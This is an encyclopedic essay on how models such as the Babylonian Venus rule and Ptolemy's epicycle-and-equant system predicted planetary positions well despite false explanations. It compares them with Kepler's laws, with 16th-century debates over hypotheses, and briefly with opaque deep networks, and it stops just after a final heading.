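# Accurate Predictive Models Built on False Explanations in the History of Science

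## Prediction, explanation and how they come apart

A scientific model can predict observations, and it can explain what produces them. Models often do both, but the history of science contains many that predicted well while describing the world wrongly. For about fourteen centuries, astronomers calculated the positions of the planets using a system of circles around a motionless Earth. Ports had useful tide tables before anyone could correctly explain how an ocean responds to the Moon, and engineers still size pipes with formulas whose constants come from trials rather than from physics. Philosophers have long debated what such cases show about truth in science. The same question now arises about deep networks, computer models that predict accurately in ways nobody has fully worked out.

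### Accuracy, mechanism and explanation

Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's forecasts match what people observe, for a stated quantity, range of cases and tolerance. A railway timetable, for example, may predict arrival times to within five minutes on weekdays but be useless on Sundays and give no information about platforms. A claim that the timetable is "accurate" is therefore vague unless it specifies all three.

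The mechanism is the set of parts and processes in the world that produce what a model predicts. An explanation here means an account of the mechanism that comes with a model, and it is false if it is wrong about what produces the observations. A fitted parameter is a number in a model that modelers set from observations rather than derive from theory. A model's range of validity is the set of conditions under which modelers have checked its accuracy or can justify it. Extrapolation is the use of a model outside the conditions under which its makers fitted and checked it.

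A predictive model may include no explanation of the mechanism behind its forecasts, a false explanation, as Ptolemy's planetary model did, or a partly true one. For example, the equilibrium theory of tides correctly attributes tides to the gravity of the Moon and Sun, but it is wrong about how the water moves, because it assumes that the sea takes at each moment the shape that would balance their pull.

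### The sky in outline

Astronomers fix a planet's place in the sky with two angles measured relative to the ecliptic, the circle that the Sun appears to trace among the stars in a year. Celestial longitude runs along the ecliptic from 0° to 360°, starting where the Sun stands at the March equinox, and celestial latitude is the distance north or south of it. Small angles are usually given in minutes of arc, which are sixtieths of a degree; the full Moon is about 30 minutes wide. Johannes Kepler published three laws of planetary motion in 1609 and 1619. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. The square of the time *T* that a planet takes to orbit the Sun grows as the cube of its mean distance *a* from it. In years and Earth distances, *T*² = *a*³,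 which gives Venus, at 0.723 of the Earth's distance, a period of 0.615 years. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, supplied a cause for these motions. Two bodies of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with a force *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is a constant of nature. Kepler's laws follow from it for one planet and the Sun alone, and the pulls of the other planets produce small departures from them.

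### Venus every eight years

Babylonian astronomy offers a good example of a predictive model with no explanation. For some seven centuries, until the first century AD, astronomers in the city of Babylon recorded their observations of the planets on clay tablets. They found that each planet's behaviour nearly repeats after a certain number of years, so an old record can serve as a forecast. Venus takes eight years, during which it goes through five synodic periods. A synodic period is the time Venus takes to return to the same position relative to the Sun as seen from the Earth, about 584 days. Over the eight years Venus appears five times as morning star and five times as evening star, and then the pattern starts again on almost the same dates.

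The Babylonian calendar used lunar months, about 99 of them to eight years. Five synodic periods of Venus are slightly shorter than 99 months, so the astronomers subtracted four days. If Venus first appeared in the morning sky on the 20th of some month, the corresponding appearance should fall on about the 16th of the month 99 months later. Ninety-nine months of 29.53 days make 2,923.5 days, and subtracting four leaves 2,919.5. This is close to the modern figure for five synodic periods, which the University of Nevada, Las Vegas gives as 2,919.6 days.

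Gray (2009), in *A Study of Babylonian Goal-Year Planetary Astronomy*, tested rules of this sort against modern calculations of when the events took place. For Venus, the eight-year rule predicted 98% of first and last appearances to within one day. A 16-year period did equally well, but a 64-year period, equal to eight of the eight-year cycles, predicted only 69% to within a day. The likely reason is that Venus returns after eight years to a point about 2.5° short of its earlier position, and the dates of its first and last appearances depend on where it is in the zodiac. This shift hardly matters over one cycle but grows to about 20° over eight.

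Any claim of accuracy must specify what is being predicted, as Jupiter shows. Gray found that 97% of events such as the planet's first and last appearances and its stations (the points where it seems to halt and turn back) recur after 71 years within a day of the expected date. For the dates on which Jupiter passes particular bright stars, the figure is 30% at best. The Babylonians used an 83-year period for those dates, which raises the figure to 55%. The right tolerance also differs between planets. An error of one day matters for Mercury, which moves about a degree in that time, but matters very little for Saturn near a station, when it is almost at rest against the stars.

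Predictive accuracy can improve without any new knowledge of the mechanism. Caravella, in *Triangles in the Sky*, shows how this works for Mars, where combining cycles gives better ones and requires no knowledge of what moves the planet. Mars completes 7 synodic periods in a little under 15 years and 8 in a little over 17. Because one cycle runs short and the other long, their sum, 15 synodic periods in 32 years, is more accurate than either. Adding the 15-year cycle again gives 47 years, and adding 32 to 47 gives 79 years, with 37 synodic periods and 42 circuits of the zodiac. By Gray's figures, with the average date correction for each period, the share of Mars's appearances, stations and similar events that recur within three days rises from 26% at 15 years to 63% at 32, 81% at 47 and 97% at 79.

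In the last centuries BC the Babylonians also computed tables of planetary positions by arithmetic. De Jong suggests how they derived the basic period of their Venus tables. Every eight years Venus completes five synodic periods but falls 2.5° short of its starting place, so it needs 360 ÷ 2.5 = 144 such cycles to return there. Those cycles contain 144 × 5 = 720 synodic periods and last 144 × 8 = 1,152 years, less one year for the full circle lost, which gives 1,151. No archive in Babylon went back that far; the number was calculated from a short cycle and a measured drift. The tables based on it varied in accuracy. De Jong estimates that one of them has a typical error of about 2° for Venus's last evening appearances and about 7° for its last morning appearances.

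Scribes used two methods to calculate such tables. One divided the zodiac into zones and gave the planet a fixed step in each, while the other let the steps grow and shrink by equal amounts from line to line of the table. The two would contradict each other as descriptions of how a planet travels, but they could coexist as ways of calculating. Rochberg (2018), in *Reasoning, Representing, and Modeling in Babylonian Astronomy*, finds in them "a distinct disinterest in cosmology or physical explanation". She notes that the scribes did have beliefs about the heavens, prominently about gods and their signs, but that these played no part in the mathematics. The model therefore lacks an explanation, though the people who used it may have had one. However, Steele (2025), in *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science*, reports that historians still disagree over whether this astronomy was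 a science, largely because they disagree over whether it contained theories or only numbers that fitted the observations.

Kepler's third law supplies the mechanism missing from the Venus rule. Venus orbits the Sun in 0.615 years, so it completes 13 orbits while the Earth completes 8, and overtakes the Earth 13 − 8 = 5 times. The rule had been in use for two thousand years before anyone could give that reason. In the meantime, essentially the same fitted parameter passed from the rule, which had no explanation, into the model that Claudius Ptolemy built in Alexandria in the second century AD, which had a false one. Jones and Duke, in *Ptolemy's Planetary Mean Motions Revisited*, identify Ptolemy's periods as the Babylonian ones with small corrections. His version for Venus is five returns in eight years less about 2.3 days.

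### How a wrong account can give a right answer

Part of the answer is plain logic. An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. Validity does not require that the premises be true:

> All fish are mammals, and all whales are fish.
> Therefore all whales are mammals.

Both premises are false, the reasoning is valid and the conclusion is true. Similarly, an astronomer might assume an arrangement of circles, calculate a planet's longitude from it and then check the sky. If the planet is somewhere else, the assumptions, the calculation or the observation must contain a mistake. If the planet is where it should be, logic alone does not settle whether the circles exist. Sixteenth-century astronomers disagreed about how much this should worry them.

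The whale argument gets one conclusion right by luck, but a useful model has to be right repeatedly. A model built on false assumptions can do this if its errors cancel. For example, a navigator might believe that a ship making 10 knots (nautical miles an hour) makes only 8, and use a sandglass that runs fast, counting five hours for every four that pass. After four hours, the navigator calculates a distance of 8 × 5 = 40 nautical miles, which matches the true distance of 10 × 4 = 40. The distance will be right on every voyage at that speed with that glass, but the navigator's figures for speed and time will both be wrong. Correcting only one of two errors that cancel can make predictions worse. With an accurate sandglass, the navigator would calculate 8 × 4 = 32 nautical miles, which is 8 too few.

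### What a deep network is

A deep network is a model with many layers of numerical weights, which a training program sets from examples. The input, such as the past positions of a planet, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums (a common one replaces every negative value with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the prediction. The weights start as random numbers. For each batch of examples, the program compares the predictions with the known answers, uses calculus to find a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and makes that change. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. The weights are fitted parameters. The largest networks have many billions of them, while the Venus rule has two, the 99 months and the four days. With that many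 parameters, a network can match its training examples just by storing them, so developers keep some examples out of training and measure accuracy on these held-out data.

A network of this kind is an opaque model, meaning that its users cannot tell from its inner workings why it gives a particular answer. Anyone who has the file can print every weight and repeat every multiplication, but nobody can fully translate those numbers into reasons. Researchers have worked out what some parts of some networks do. A model can lack an explanation without being opaque. The Venus rule does not explain what moves Venus, yet its user can see that the answer comes from an old date and a subtraction.

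### Judging falsehood claim by claim

The historical cases are Ptolemy's planetary circles, the early tide tables and several engineering formulas. The evidence on neural networks comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026, some of which used networks trained on orbits. The word "false" needs care in all these cases, because a model combines many claims and some can be wrong while others are right. Ptolemy was wrong that the Earth stands still, but his figure for the time Venus takes to complete five returns, about eight years, was right to within two hours. An engineering formula may make no claim about a mechanism, in which case it can be inaccurate, or useless outside its range, but it has no explanation that could be false.

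Even Newton's law of gravitation is false by a strict standard. Mercury's orbit turns about 0.7 arcminutes per century more than the law predicts. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounts for the difference and does away with Newton's force acting across empty space. Few people would class Newton with Ptolemy for this reason, since the Sun does govern the planets' motion and its influence weakens with distance very nearly as Newton described. Calling a whole model false is therefore of little use unless one also knows which claim about the mechanism was wrong and whether the predictions depended on it.

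## Ptolemy's planetary model and why it predicted well

Around AD 150 Ptolemy wrote the thirteen books of astronomy now known as the *Almagest*. They give each planet a geometrical model, the model's numerical values, and tables for finding the planet on any date. The textbook chapter *The Ptolemaic universe* describes Ptolemy as the first person known to have shown how to derive such values from dated observations. Mars is the most instructive of the five planets he could see, because its orbit is the least circular after Mercury's and it comes close enough to the Earth for errors in a model to be noticeable.

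### The circles of Mars

Mars normally drifts eastward among the stars. At intervals of a little over two years, it moves backward for about two months before resuming its course (*From Kepler to Ptolemy 5*, 2024). This happens around opposition, when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky. The backward loops differ in width and are unevenly spaced around the zodiac.

By about the third century BC, Greek astronomers could produce such loops with two circles. The planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, while the epicycle's centre travels round a large one, the deferent, in the same direction. The two motions add up on the outer part of the epicycle and oppose each other on the inner part. If the motion on the epicycle is faster there, an observer on the Earth sees the planet go backward.

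With the Earth at the centre of the deferent, the loops are all equally wide and equally spaced. Astronomers therefore moved the Earth off centre. This spreads out the loops on the side nearer the Earth and bunches them on the far side, which matches the sky. But it also makes the near loops look wider, and Díez, Recio and Carman (2022) explain in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* that this prediction was wrong.

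Ptolemy corrected the widths with a third point, the equant. It lies on a straight line with the Earth and the deferent's centre, and the centre is midway between the other two. The epicycle's centre stays on the deferent but covers equal angles in equal times only as seen from the equant. It therefore travels more slowly on the side of the deferent near the equant, around the point farthest from the Earth (the apogee), and faster on the opposite side, around the point nearest the Earth (the perigee).

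For Mars, Ptolemy gave the deferent a radius of 60 units and the epicycle a radius of 39;30 (39 and 30/60, or 39.5). The Earth and the equant each lie 6 units from the deferent's centre, so each eccentricity is 6/60 = 0.1. The 60 only sets the scale, and the other values are fitted parameters. The table shows the loop widths calculated from these values. In the second row, the Earth lies 12 units from the centre, as the spacing of the loops requires. The last row follows from Kepler's laws, with the Earth's orbit simplified to a circle.

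| Arrangement | Loop at apogee | Loop at perigee |
|---|---|---|
| Earth at the deferent's centre | 16° | 16° |
| Earth off centre, no equant | 11° | 32° |
| Earth off centre, with equant | 20° | 11° |
| Kepler's laws | 19° | 11° |

Without the equant, the loop at perigee is about three times as wide as the one at apogee, when it should be narrower. Evans (1984), in *On the function and the probable origin of Ptolemy's equant*, used the loops of Mars to show that the model needs both the off-centre deferent and the equant, and suggested that a similar study probably led Ptolemy to the equant. Ptolemy does not say how he found it, and his reason for putting the deferent's centre exactly halfway between the Earth and the equant is also unclear. *The Ptolemaic universe* favours the view that observations of Venus suggested the halfway point and that he extended it to Mars, Jupiter and Saturn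 by analogy.

### From a date to a longitude

The epicycle's centre takes 687 days to go round the deferent, which is 0.524° a day as seen from the equant. Mars takes 780 days to go round the epicycle, or 0.462° a day, measured from the line that runs from the equant through the epicycle's centre. The two rates add up to 0.986° a day, the Sun's average motion. In Ptolemy's model, the line from the epicycle's centre to Mars therefore turns once a year and always stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the mean Sun, an imaginary Sun that moves at a constant speed. In the 79-year Babylonian cycle for Mars, the 42 circuits and 37 synodic periods likewise add up to 79.

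Suppose that on day 0 the epicycle's centre is at the apogee and Mars is on the far side of the epicycle, so the Earth, the epicycle's centre and Mars lie in a straight line. Five steps give Mars's position 100 days later. "Along" means in the direction from the Earth to the apogee, and "across" means at right angles to it.

1. As seen from the equant, the epicycle's centre has moved 52.4°. Mars has moved 46.2° round the epicycle.
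2. The epicycle's centre must lie 60 units from the centre of the deferent. Its distance from the equant is therefore √(60² − 6² sin² 52.4°) − 6 cos 52.4° = 56.2.
3. Measured from the Earth, the epicycle's centre is 12 + 56.2 cos 52.4° = 46.3 units along and 56.2 sin 52.4° = 44.5 units across.
4. The line from there to Mars points 52.4° + 46.2° = 98.6° away from the direction of the apogee. It adds 39.5 cos 98.6° = −5.9 units along and 39.5 sin 98.6° = 39.1 units across.
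5. Mars is thus 40.4 units along and 83.6 across. The angle whose tangent is 83.6/40.4 is 64.2°.

Mars's longitude is the apogee's longitude plus 64.2°. Ptolemy used a table of chords where a modern reader would use sines and cosines. He also drew up tables of corrections to the average motion, which spared his users most of the geometry.

The same arithmetic produces the loops. When the epicycle's centre is at the apogee and Mars is on the near side of the epicycle, Mars is 66 − 39.5 = 26.5 units from the Earth. Its motion around the epicycle carries it backward by 0.68 units a day, while the epicycle's centre advances by 0.49. The net backward motion is 0.19 units a day, which is about 0.4° as seen from the Earth. At the perigee Mars comes within 14.5 units, which by itself would make the backward motion look larger. But the equant makes the epicycle's centre move faster there, at 0.60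 units a day, so the net backward motion falls to 0.08 units, or about 0.3°, a day.

### The Earth's orbit inside the epicycle

Although no planet moves on an epicycle around an empty point, the model works because an observer on the Earth sees a combination of two real motions, that of Mars around the Sun and that of the Earth around the Sun. The arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum of an arrow from the Earth to the Sun and an arrow from the Sun to Mars, which can be added in either order. Ptolemy in effect drew the longer arrow, from the Sun to Mars, first, so his deferent reproduces the orbit of Mars around the Sun. His epicycle reproduces the Sun's yearly path as seen from the Earth, which is the Earth's own orbit with the direction from Sun to Earth reversed.

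The sizes of the circles agree with this reading. The radius of Mars's epicycle is 39.5/60 = 0.658 of its deferent's radius. Mars is on average 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and 1/1.524 = 0.656, so Ptolemy's ratio is within about 0.3% of the true one. Ptolemy's ratio for Jupiter is 0.192, the same as the true one, and his ratio for Saturn is 0.11, compared with a true ratio of 0.105. Venus orbits closer to the Sun than the Earth does, so its deferent stands for the Earth's orbit and its epicycle for its own orbit. Ptolemy's ratio for Venus is 0.719, and the true one is 0.723.

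The timing of the epicycles also matches the Earth's orbit. In Ptolemy's system, the lines from the epicycles' centres to Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all stay parallel to the direction of the mean Sun, and nothing in the system explains why. If all three epicycles are copies of the Earth's orbit, this alignment follows automatically.

Ptolemy fitted his model to directions in the sky, but it also gives good relative distances for Mars. The planet's greatest distance in the model is 66 + 39.5 = 105.5 units and its least is 14.5, a ratio of 7.3. Kepler's laws, again with a circular orbit for the Earth, give 7.0. In the model, Mars comes much closer at opposition, so it should look brighter while it moves backward, and it does. Díez and colleagues count this as a successful prediction of something Ptolemy had not used to build the model. He chose the direction in which Mars travels on the epicycle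 from changes in its apparent speed, and the brightening follows from that choice.

### How the equant imitates Kepler's laws

Seen from the Sun, Mars appears to speed up and slow down for two reasons. It moves faster when it is nearer the Sun, and any given speed looks faster from close by. For a nearly circular orbit, the two effects are about equal. Ptolemy's model includes both in the same proportion. The equant changes the planet's real speed, and the Earth's displacement from the deferent's centre changes its apparent speed.

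One can test how close the imitation is by putting the Sun where Ptolemy put the Earth and leaving out the epicycle. The planet then moves on a circle of radius 1, with the Sun at a distance *e* from the centre and the equant at the same distance on the other side. The mean anomaly *M* is an angle that grows at a steady rate from zero at perihelion, the planet's closest point to the Sun, to 360° one orbit later. In the equant model, *M* is the planet's angle from perihelion as seen from the equant. The model has to predict the true anomaly *T*, which is the planet's angle from perihelion as seen from the Sun.

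The angle *T* − *M* is the one that the Sun and the equant make as seen from the planet. Since the planet lies on the circle, its distance from the equant is *e* cos *M* + √(1 − *e*² sin² *M*). A perpendicular from the Sun to the line between equant and planet has length 2*e* sin *M* and meets that line 2*e* cos *M* from the equant. It follows that

tan(*T* − *M*) = 2*e* sin *M* / (√(1 − *e*² sin² *M*) − *e* cos *M*).

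When *e* is small, the right-hand side is close to 2*e* sin *M* × (1 + *e* cos *M*). Because 2 sin *M* cos *M* = sin 2*M*, the equant model gives, in radians,

*T* ≈ *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + *e*² sin 2*M*,

the series in Fitzpatrick (2010), *Model of Ptolemy*.

For Kepler's ellipse, *e* is the distance from the centre to the Sun as a fraction of half the ellipse's length. The area law fixes how fast *T* grows at each distance from the Sun, and the shape of the ellipse fixes the distance at each *T*. Together they give

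d*T*/d*M* = (1 + *e* cos *T*)² / (1 − *e*²)^(3/2).

Substituting *M* + 2*e* sin *M* for *T* on the right and keeping terms up to *e*² leaves 1 + 2*e* cos *M* + (5/2)*e*² cos 2*M*. Adding this up from perihelion onward yields

*T* ≈ *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M*,

which is also what Fitzpatrick (2010) obtains by a different route.

The two series share their largest correction and differ only by (1/4)*e*² sin 2*M*. The difference is greatest an eighth of a period before and after perihelion and aphelion, the farthest point from the Sun. For Mars, with *e* = 0.0934, it reaches 0.0022 radians, or about 7.5 minutes of arc, a quarter of the full Moon's width. The omitted terms raise it to 9 minutes on the perihelion side and lower it to 6 on the aphelion side, but a slight change in the circle's eccentricity evens this out. *The Ptolemaic universe* likewise puts the equant within 10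 minutes of modern theory, even for Mars. These angles are measured at the Sun. Near opposition, when Mars is much closer to the Earth than to the Sun, they appear about three times as large from the Earth.

*From Kepler to Ptolemy 4* (2024) explains the agreement more directly with a diagram of areas. By Kepler's second law, the line from the Sun to the planet should have swept a quarter of the orbit's area a quarter of a period after aphelion. In the equant model, the line from the equant to the planet is then perpendicular to the long axis. The region swept from the Sun lacks a thin slice of an exact quarter circle but gains a thin triangle of nearly the same area. For Mars, the total falls short of a quarter by about 3 parts in 10,000.

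An off-centre circle with uniform motion can also match the largest correction if the Sun lies 2*e* from the centre. The error in angle is then three times that of the equant, about 22 minutes for Mars, which is still small. But the distance from the Sun varies twice as much as it should, as Fitzpatrick points out. This would hardly matter to an observer on the Sun, but seen from the Earth, the distance affects how wide the loops look, which is why the arrangement without an equant fails so badly in the table.

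Ptolemy's halfway placement is a good compromise between accurate angles and accurate distances. According to *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026), placing the Sun and the equant at distances in the ratio 5:3 from the circle's centre gives excellent angles throughout the orbit but makes the distances inaccurate. Kepler allowed an uneven split in his substitute model of Mars. Ptolemy could not detect the remaining error. Fitzpatrick (2010) concludes in *Kepler's Model of the Solar System* that Ptolemy's observations could not have distinguished an ellipse from an off-centre circle.

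### Mercury and the comets

The equant closely imitates Kepler's laws only when orbits are nearly circular, because the gap between the two grows with the square of the eccentricity, *e*. For Mercury, with *e* = 0.206, the formula gives a gap of 36 minutes of arc. The terms it leaves out matter at that eccentricity, and a full calculation puts the greatest gap at about 54 minutes.

The comparison fails for a comet. The page *Kepler's Equation* extends Kepler's series to terms in *e*⁶. The next correction after those above is (1/12)*e*³(13 sin 3*M* − 3 sin *M*). Such terms soon become negligible for a planet, but Halley's Comet has an eccentricity of 0.967, whose powers shrink very slowly. A quarter of a period after perihelion, the comet's true anomaly is 83° ahead of its mean anomaly. The series gives 111° to first order, 42° to third order and 132° to fifth order. Above an eccentricity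 of about 0.66, adding terms does not generally bring the series closer to the correct value.

The equant model uses exact trigonometry instead of a series, but it fails for the comet as well. When the mean anomaly is 10°, the true anomaly is 143° ahead of it, but the equant model puts it only 84° ahead. The model is therefore accurate only for orbits of low eccentricity. Ptolemy could not have stated that condition, because it refers to orbits around the Sun, and the planets he could see were a less severe test than a comet because their orbits are less eccentric.

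### Errors of structure and errors of parameters

Some of the errors in Ptolemy's predictions come from the arrangement of his circles and some from the numbers he chose for them. In 2019 Carman and Recio separated the two by comparing his models with ideal ones that obey Kepler's first two laws. For Mars, as Díez and colleagues summarise it, the method turns Kepler's model into Ptolemy's step by step.

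The conversion starts with the Earth and Mars on ellipses round the Sun. Carman and Recio replace the area law with uniform motion about the empty focus of each ellipse, which becomes an equant, and then replace the ellipses with circles. Next they hold the Earth still and let the Sun go round it. They reorder the arrows that add up to Mars's position as seen from Earth, which gives a deferent and an epicycle, and then simplify the epicycle as Ptolemy did. Holding the Earth still and reordering the arrows leave every predicted position unchanged, so Ptolemy's most famous mistake, the motionless Earth, did not make his longitudes less accurate. The errors come from the circles, the equants and the simplified epicycle.

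The epicycle stands for the Earth's orbit, which is slightly eccentric, so it should have its own eccentricity and equant. As *From Kepler to Ptolemy 10* (2025) explains, Ptolemy gave it neither, in effect replacing the true Sun with the mean Sun. Part of the Earth's eccentricity then ended up in the deferent of Mars, which is why Ptolemy's eccentricity for Mars, given above, is 0.1 while that of the planet's orbit is only 0.093. On his scale, the orbit of Mars by itself would put the equant 2 × 0.0934 × 60 = 11.2 units from the Earth. The Earth's orbit contributes another 2 × 0.0167 × 39.5 = 1.3 units in a direction about 50° away. Added as vectors, the two make almost exactly the 12 units that Ptolemy found.

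This misplaced eccentricity causes surprisingly little error in the predictions, because another error in the model compensates for it. To first order in the eccentricities, the resulting error in Mars's position is 0.66 units times the sine of its angle on the epicycle. At opposition, when Mars is close and a mistake would look largest, that angle is 180° and its sine is zero, so the error vanishes. Elsewhere it reaches about 0.7° of longitude.

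Carman and Recio found that with the best possible parameters, a Ptolemaic model of Mars always stays within 1° of Kepler's. Pointing the apogee where the orbit of Mars alone would put it, about 5° from the best direction, raises the error to almost 5° at some oppositions. At those oppositions the Earth is 54 units from the epicycle's centre but only 14.5 from Mars, so a small error in the centre's position produces a large error in the apparent position of Mars.

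Ptolemy's model of Mercury has errors of up to 7.5° even with the best parameters, because of its structure. Mercury orbits inside the Earth's path, so the epicycle represents Mercury's own orbit, which is very eccentric. But the epicycle is the one circle to which Ptolemy gave no eccentricity and no equant. Carman and Recio also tried an arrangement in which the circle representing Mercury's orbit has both, and the greatest error fell to 1.2°.

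### Fitting with unlimited epicycles

Another explanation of Ptolemy's success is that epicycles can fit anything. In 1960 the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, that a finite number of epicycles on a deferent can smoothly plot any periodic curve used in astronomy. Carman and Ramiro Serra illustrated this with an animation in which a point carried by 1,000 epicycles draws the cartoon character Homer Simpson.

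The mathematics is that of Fourier series, which build up a repeating pattern from simple oscillations. Treat the plane as the complex numbers, so that a single number *z* stands for a position. A point moving steadily round a circle of radius *a* at angular speed *k* is then *z* = *a*e^(*ikt*), where *t* is time and e is here the base of natural logarithms. A deferent with epicycles stacked on it is a sum of such terms:

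*z*(*t*) = *a*₀e^(*ik*₀*t*) + *a*₁e^(*ik*₁*t*) + *a*₂e^(*ik*₂*t*) + …

If the circles turn at whole-number multiples of one basic speed, their combined motion is a Fourier series. With enough terms, it can approximate almost any closed path that repeats with the corresponding period as closely as one likes. Each new epicycle adds two fitted parameters, its radius and its starting angle.

Such a fit is not evidence that the circles exist, because the method would have worked for any path the planet took. Díez and colleagues imagine an ancient astronomer, Ptourier, who believes that a force in the form of a Fourier series drives the planets. One could use Kepler's theory to explain Ptourier's success by translating between series and ellipses, but that would not make the supposed force an early version of anything in Kepler's theory.

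Historians who searched the astronomical books of the Middle Ages and the Renaissance have found no trace of epicycles piled upon epicycles. According to a popular legend, astronomers after Ptolemy kept adding them to correct errors until the system became unworkable. The 1968 *Encyclopædia Britannica* gave each planet 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century. When the historian Owen Gingerich challenged the figure, the publisher replied that the entry's author had died and that nobody could verify the source. The thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables apparently rest on Ptolemy's original methods. In a later book, the *Planetary Hypotheses*, Ptolemy turned his geometry into solid spheres, and *The Ptolemaic universe* puts the number of spheres needed for the whole system at 34.

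Some astronomers did add small circles, but for a different reason. Nicolaus Copernicus, who published his Sun-centred system in 1543, added a small epicycle to each planet to eliminate the equant, because he objected to circular motion that was not uniform about its own centre. This did not improve accuracy. Fitzpatrick finds that the greatest error in angle, (1/4)*e*², is the same in Ptolemy's and Copernicus's models, and the greatest error in distance is twice as large in Copernicus's.

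Fourier series also show why so few circles were enough. One can write Kepler's motion as a sum of epicycles. If *e* is small and the orbit's mean radius is 1, the main part is a circle whose centre lies 3*e*/2 from the Sun. It carries an epicycle of radius *e*/2 that turns twice per orbit. Copernicus used these proportions. The next epicycle has a radius of only 3*e*²/8, which for Mars is 0.2 on Ptolemy's scale of 60. The terms shrink quickly because the real orbit is almost a circle, whereas an arbitrary outline can need hundreds of terms.

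*The Ptolemaic universe* nevertheless calls the *Almagest*'s theory ad hoc, because it explains only what Ptolemy built into it and its users could adjust the parameters to fit new observations. The objection is fair for longitudes, which Ptolemy designed the model to reproduce, but he had few parameters to adjust. Given his theory of the Sun, the longitude of Mars depends on five numbers: the ratio of the two circles, the eccentricity, the direction of the apogee, the period and a starting position. A change that improves the fit in one part of the zodiac usually worsens it in another. No choice of the five numbers would make the model trace an arbitrary shape such as a square.

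Mercury provides a test of the two explanations. Ptolemy gave it his most elaborate model, in which the deferent's centre itself moves around a small circle. He added that circle to fit observations, some of which were very inaccurate. If flexibility explained his success, the Mercury model should have been his most accurate, but it was his least accurate. The models predicted well for planets whose circles corresponded closely to real orbits, and poorly for the others.

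## True conclusions from false premises, from Osiander to Kepler

Sixteenth-century astronomers could observe only the planets' positions in the sky, so they could not check Ptolemy's circles against the real orbits. By 1588 they had three systems for calculating those positions: Ptolemy's, Copernicus's, and a new one by Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman whose observations were the most accurate made before the telescope. In Brahe's system, the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth.

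Astronomers could not choose between the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems on accuracy alone. A study in the journal Inference compares observations from Tycho's notebooks with predictions from tables based on each system. On 1 May 1564, when Tycho was 17, the Ptolemaic tables were closer for Venus and Saturn and the Copernican ones for Mars and Jupiter. When Mars reached opposition in August 1593, the Ptolemaic tables put it 5°18′ too far ahead and the Copernican ones about 4°8′ too far behind. Astronomers also disagreed about what an accurate prediction proved.

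### Osiander, Clavius and Ursus

Copernicus's book of 1543 opened with an unsigned preface by Andreas Osiander, a German theologian who oversaw the printing. An astronomer, in Osiander's view, should observe carefully and then adopt "whatever causes or hypotheses he pleases", provided that the right positions follow from them. His argument amounts to this:

> Nobody can know the true causes of the motions in the sky, and astronomers need only a hypothesis that gives the right positions. Therefore an astronomical hypothesis need not be true.

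The second premise is sound for anyone who only wants a table of positions. The first is much more doubtful, and Osiander's evidence for it was poor. He pointed out that Ptolemy's epicycle would make Venus look more than four times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, which he thought all experience contradicted. Venus's width actually changes about sixfold, so the prediction he used as an example of a useful falsehood was correct. Nobody could check it yet, because the planet's disc is never much more than one minute of arc across, too small for the naked eye to measure.

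Christoph Clavius, a Jesuit mathematician in Rome, argued in his commentary on a standard astronomy textbook that eccentric circles and epicycles must exist, because they predict future eclipses and fictions could not. Copernicus's predictions were a problem for this argument because they assumed a moving Earth. Clavius replied that true conclusions can follow from false premises, and that physics and Scripture showed that the Earth does not move.

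True conclusions can follow from false premises, but this applies to Ptolemy's system as much as to Copernicus's. The choice between them therefore depends on the arguments from physics and Scripture, which accurate predictions do not strengthen. At most, Clavius could use predictive success to support the parts that the two systems share, the eccentric circles and epicycles, and these also turned out to be wrong.

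Nicolaus Raimarus Ursus, Tycho's predecessor as imperial mathematician in Prague, went further. Tycho had accused him of stealing the Tychonic system, and Ursus answered in 1597 with a book on astronomical hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler*, he defined a hypothesis as a "fictitious supposition" that astronomers introduce to calculate the motions of the heavenly bodies. Under this definition, it makes no sense to ask which hypothesis is true. This view was attractive because three incompatible systems gave nearly the same positions.

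Some astronomical devices do fit Ursus's description, though astronomers cannot settle by definition whether the Earth moves. For example, an off-centre circle and a centred circle with a small epicycle give the same apparent path for the Sun, so an astronomer may use whichever is more convenient.

### Kepler's replies

Kepler first answered this kind of scepticism in the *Mysterium Cosmographicum* of 1596, a defence of Copernicus. He accepted that false premises can give a true conclusion, but only by accident. He argued that a false premise would be exposed when applied to a related matter, unless its defender could keep adding false assumptions to rescue it. Copernicus's hypothesis, in his view, needed no such rescue when astronomers reasoned from one phenomenon to another. He answered anyone who said the same of Ptolemy by pointing out that the old hypotheses gave no reason for some main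 features of the sky, such as the way the epicycles' motions match the Sun's.

Kepler developed the point in a defence of Tycho against Ursus. The introduction to a Slovenian translation, Kepler (2008), *Zagovor Tycha proti Ursu*, dates the work to about Christmas 1600 and explains that Tycho had asked for it. Kepler agreed because he hoped to get access to Tycho's observations. Martens (2000), in *Kepler's Philosophy and the New Astronomy*, notes that Kepler usually presented his philosophical views as solutions to problems in other fields, and treats this work as an exception. Tycho died in 1601, and Kepler did not publish the defence.

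In the defence, Kepler says that truth follows from falsehood "only by chance and not always", when the error in one proposition combines with another proposition, true or false, that is suited to producing a true conclusion. Two hypotheses may also agree on some conclusions and differ on others. Tufts University's *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes, quotes Kepler's remark that even when two hypotheses agree in geometry, "each hypothesis will have its own peculiar corollary in the physical realm".

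Kepler's claim, then, has two parts:

1. A false hypothesis can give a true result in one matter, by chance.
2. When astronomers join it to what they know about other matters, it will give a false result somewhere.

The first part is ordinary logic. The second is trivial in one sense, since every false hypothesis implies itself and so has at least one false consequence. Kepler needed the stronger claim that a false hypothesis will have a false consequence astronomers can observe, which logic does not guarantee. His work on Mars, which he had begun in 1600, provides a test of this claim.

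### A false model that passed its test

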